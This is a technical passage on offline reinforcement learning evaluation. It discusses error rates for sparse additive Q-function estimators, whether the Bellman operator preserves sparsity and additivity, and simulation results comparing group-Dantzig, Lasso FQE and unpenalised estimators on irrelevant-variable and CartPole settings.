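Suppose the component functions have p bounded derivatives, for a whole number p of at least 3, and L grows as n^(1/(2p−1)), where n is the total number of transitions. Zhao and colleagues prove that with high probability the largest error in the value function V(x) over all states is at most of order

d₀ L log(max(n, D))/√n.

If the target policy is deterministic and the starting distribution has bounded density, the error in the average value has the same form, with √L in place of L. The table compares the resulting rates for p = 3 with the general minimax rate for the Q-function, omitting logarithms.

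| Assumption and quantity | Rate | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function of 100 coordinates, L2 error | n^(−3/106) | 4 × 10^10 times as many |
| Sparse additive, largest error in V(x) | n^(−3/10) | 10 times as many |
| Sparse additive, error in the average value | n^(−2/5) | 6 times as many |

The bound depends on the ambient dimension D only through log(max(n, D)), so D has no effect until it exceeds the number of transitions, n. With 2,000 transitions, a million variables would increase the bound by a factor of only 1.8. The number of relevant variables, d₀, is more restricted, because the proof requires it to grow more slowly than n^(1/(4p−2)), which is about 4 when p = 3 and n is one million.

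The bound also holds for a small number of long trajectories, provided that the process's dependence on its past decays exponentially fast. According to Zhao and colleagues, the guarantee for Lasso FQE instead requires enough separate episodes, and longer episodes alone cannot bring its probability of failure to zero.

### Whether the Bellman equation preserves sparsity and additivity

A reward that depends on few variables does not ensure a sparse Q-function. Suppose the reward depends only on x₁, but tomorrow's x₁ depends on today's x₂, tomorrow's x₂ depends on today's x₃, and so on. The rewards up to k steps ahead then depend on k + 1 of today's variables. Discounting reduces the influence of the later variables but does not remove it.

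Zhao and colleagues prove that the Q-function depends on the state only through the relevant variables if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the reward and the whole distribution of the next state depend on the current state only through those variables. The second is that the reward, the target policy and the next values of the relevant variables depend on the current state only through those variables. Either condition is enough because the Bellman operator then turns any function of the relevant variables into another such function. A target policy that reacts to an otherwise irrelevant variable can break the second condition, because that variable then affects later actions.

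Neither condition preserves additivity. If the next x₁ is the current x₁ + x₂ plus noise, its expected square contains the product x₁x₂. A target policy can also create interactions. If it chooses the action based on x₁, and the two actions have different component functions of x₂, the value of the next state depends on x₁ and x₂ jointly. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume directly that the Q-function is additive.

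Irrelevant variables are plausible when a database records everything available, as many hospital systems do. Additivity is harder to justify in control problems. For example, a pole leaning left is in danger of falling if it is also moving left but may recover if it is moving right, so the effect of angle on the value depends on velocity.

Data can only partly test these assumptions. Zhao and colleagues propose a screening rule that keeps every relevant variable with high probability, but it requires a known lower limit on the size of the relevant effects and may keep irrelevant variables too. To look for interactions among 100 variables, a user would have to check 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

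### Simulations with irrelevant variables

Zhao and colleagues compared their estimator with Lasso FQE and with the spline estimator without a sparsity penalty from *Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning*. In their first simulation, the reward depended on four of 10 or 100 state variables and included the products x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, so the true Q-function was not additive. They used γ = 0.8 and estimated the value at one state, x = 0, in 100 runs per setting. The table gives root mean squared errors for some settings.

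| State variables | Trajectories × steps | No penalty | Lasso FQE | Group-Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 × 20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 50 × 40 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 20 × 20 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 30 × 40 | 5.65 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 × 30 | 18.53 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 × 40 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Going from 10 to 100 variables increased the group-Dantzig error by 6% to 75%, depending on the setting. The theoretical bound is the same in both cases, since every data set had at least 400 transitions. The unpenalised estimator did as well as the group-Dantzig estimator with 400 transitions but failed badly with 1,500. This is probably because its error peaks when the number of transitions is close to the number of coefficients, which was 1,602 here. This is a familiar problem in least squares.

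The variables in this simulation evolve in pairs, and the paper puts all four entries of each pair's transition matrix between 0.80 and 0.90. Such a matrix would make the pair grow by a factor of at least 1.6 per step, so the discounted rewards would have no finite sum. The small errors suggest that the actual simulation differed from this description.

In their second simulation, Zhao and colleagues added 76 random noise variables to CartPole's four state variables. The target policy pushed left or right with equal probability, γ was 0.98, and the true value at x = 0 was about 33.5. The Q-function was again not additive.

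| Trajectories × steps | No penalty | Lasso FQE | Group-Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| 80 × 50 | 358 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| 50 × 70 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 70 × 50 | 17.5 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| 80 × 70 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

The error of 358 is more than ten times the value itself. The group-Dantzig estimator was the most accurate in every setting, with errors between 4% and 26% of the true value, though its average estimate was always too high. Its error also differed between datasets of the same size. With 3,500 transitions, the error was 1.9 for 50 trajectories of 70 steps and 7.2 for 70 trajectories of 50 steps, although the theoretical bound is the same for both.

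Irrelevant variables are easiest to discard when they are independent noise. Medical measurements are often strongly correlated, so an irrelevant one can stand in for a relevant one. Strong correlation also makes the restricted eigenvalue condition harder to satisfy.

### What other experiments vary

A test of the curse of dimensionality should change the number of coordinates and keep everything else fixed. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) does this for a related problem, inferring rewards from observed choices. It adds as many as 100 dummy variables, each with 20 possible values, for about 10^130 possible states. The average percentage error of its method rises only to about 10%.

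Other experiments keep the state space fixed and vary the mismatch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a programme of family visits with five levels of family functioning. The two policies stay the same, but as the horizon grows from 4 steps to 64, the variance of the density ratio between their state distributions rises from 0.13 to 6.28. By the usual measure, this reduces the effective sample size of 500 trajectories from about 440 to 69. Importance sampling over whole trajectories does much worse. Its mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.06 to 1.64 per step, depending on the state, so after 64 steps it is at least 48 and could be far larger.

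| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, CartPole images | 4,500 or 18,000 numbers per image, some network settings | the task and policies | similar estimates |
| Zhao and colleagues, first simulation | 10 or 100 state variables | the four relevant variables | error up by 6% to 75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, CartPole | number and length of trajectories | 80 state variables | error falls mainly with length |
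| *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* | up to 100 dummy variables | the underlying choice problem | error up to about 10% |
| *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* | horizon of 4 to 64 steps | five states and both policies | variance of the density ratio up from 0.13 to 6.28 |

All the experiments here that change the dimension do so by adding redundant or irrelevant coordinates. They support the claim that a large D can be harmless, but they do not test how the error grows with d, the number of coordinates that matter. The simulations by Duan and colleagues with different eigenvalue decays come closer to testing this, since in their theory a slower decay has the same effect as a larger d, but their data had no policy mismatch.

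Good features do not remove the problem of mismatch. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) used features from neural networks already trained on the same task, and errors still grew substantially unless the mismatch was very mild. This agrees with the lower bounds for linear features, which show that a correct and compact representation is not enough.

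Larger benchmarks mostly compare estimators across tasks. Ji and colleagues cite two, by Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) and by Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), as evidence that FQE with neural networks works well in large problems. More recently, *STITCH-OPE* (2025) introduced a method that joins short trajectories generated by a diffusion model. The paper compares this method with FQE, importance sampling and four other estimators on three simulated robots, using ten target policies for each robot and γ = 0.99.

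Such comparisons can show which estimator to try first on a similar robot, but they cannot isolate the effect of dimension. The hopper in that benchmark has 11 state and 3 action coordinates, while the half-cheetah and the walker each have 17 state and 6 action coordinates. The hopper's dynamics, rewards and target policies also differ from theirs, and any of these differences could make its value easier or harder to estimate.
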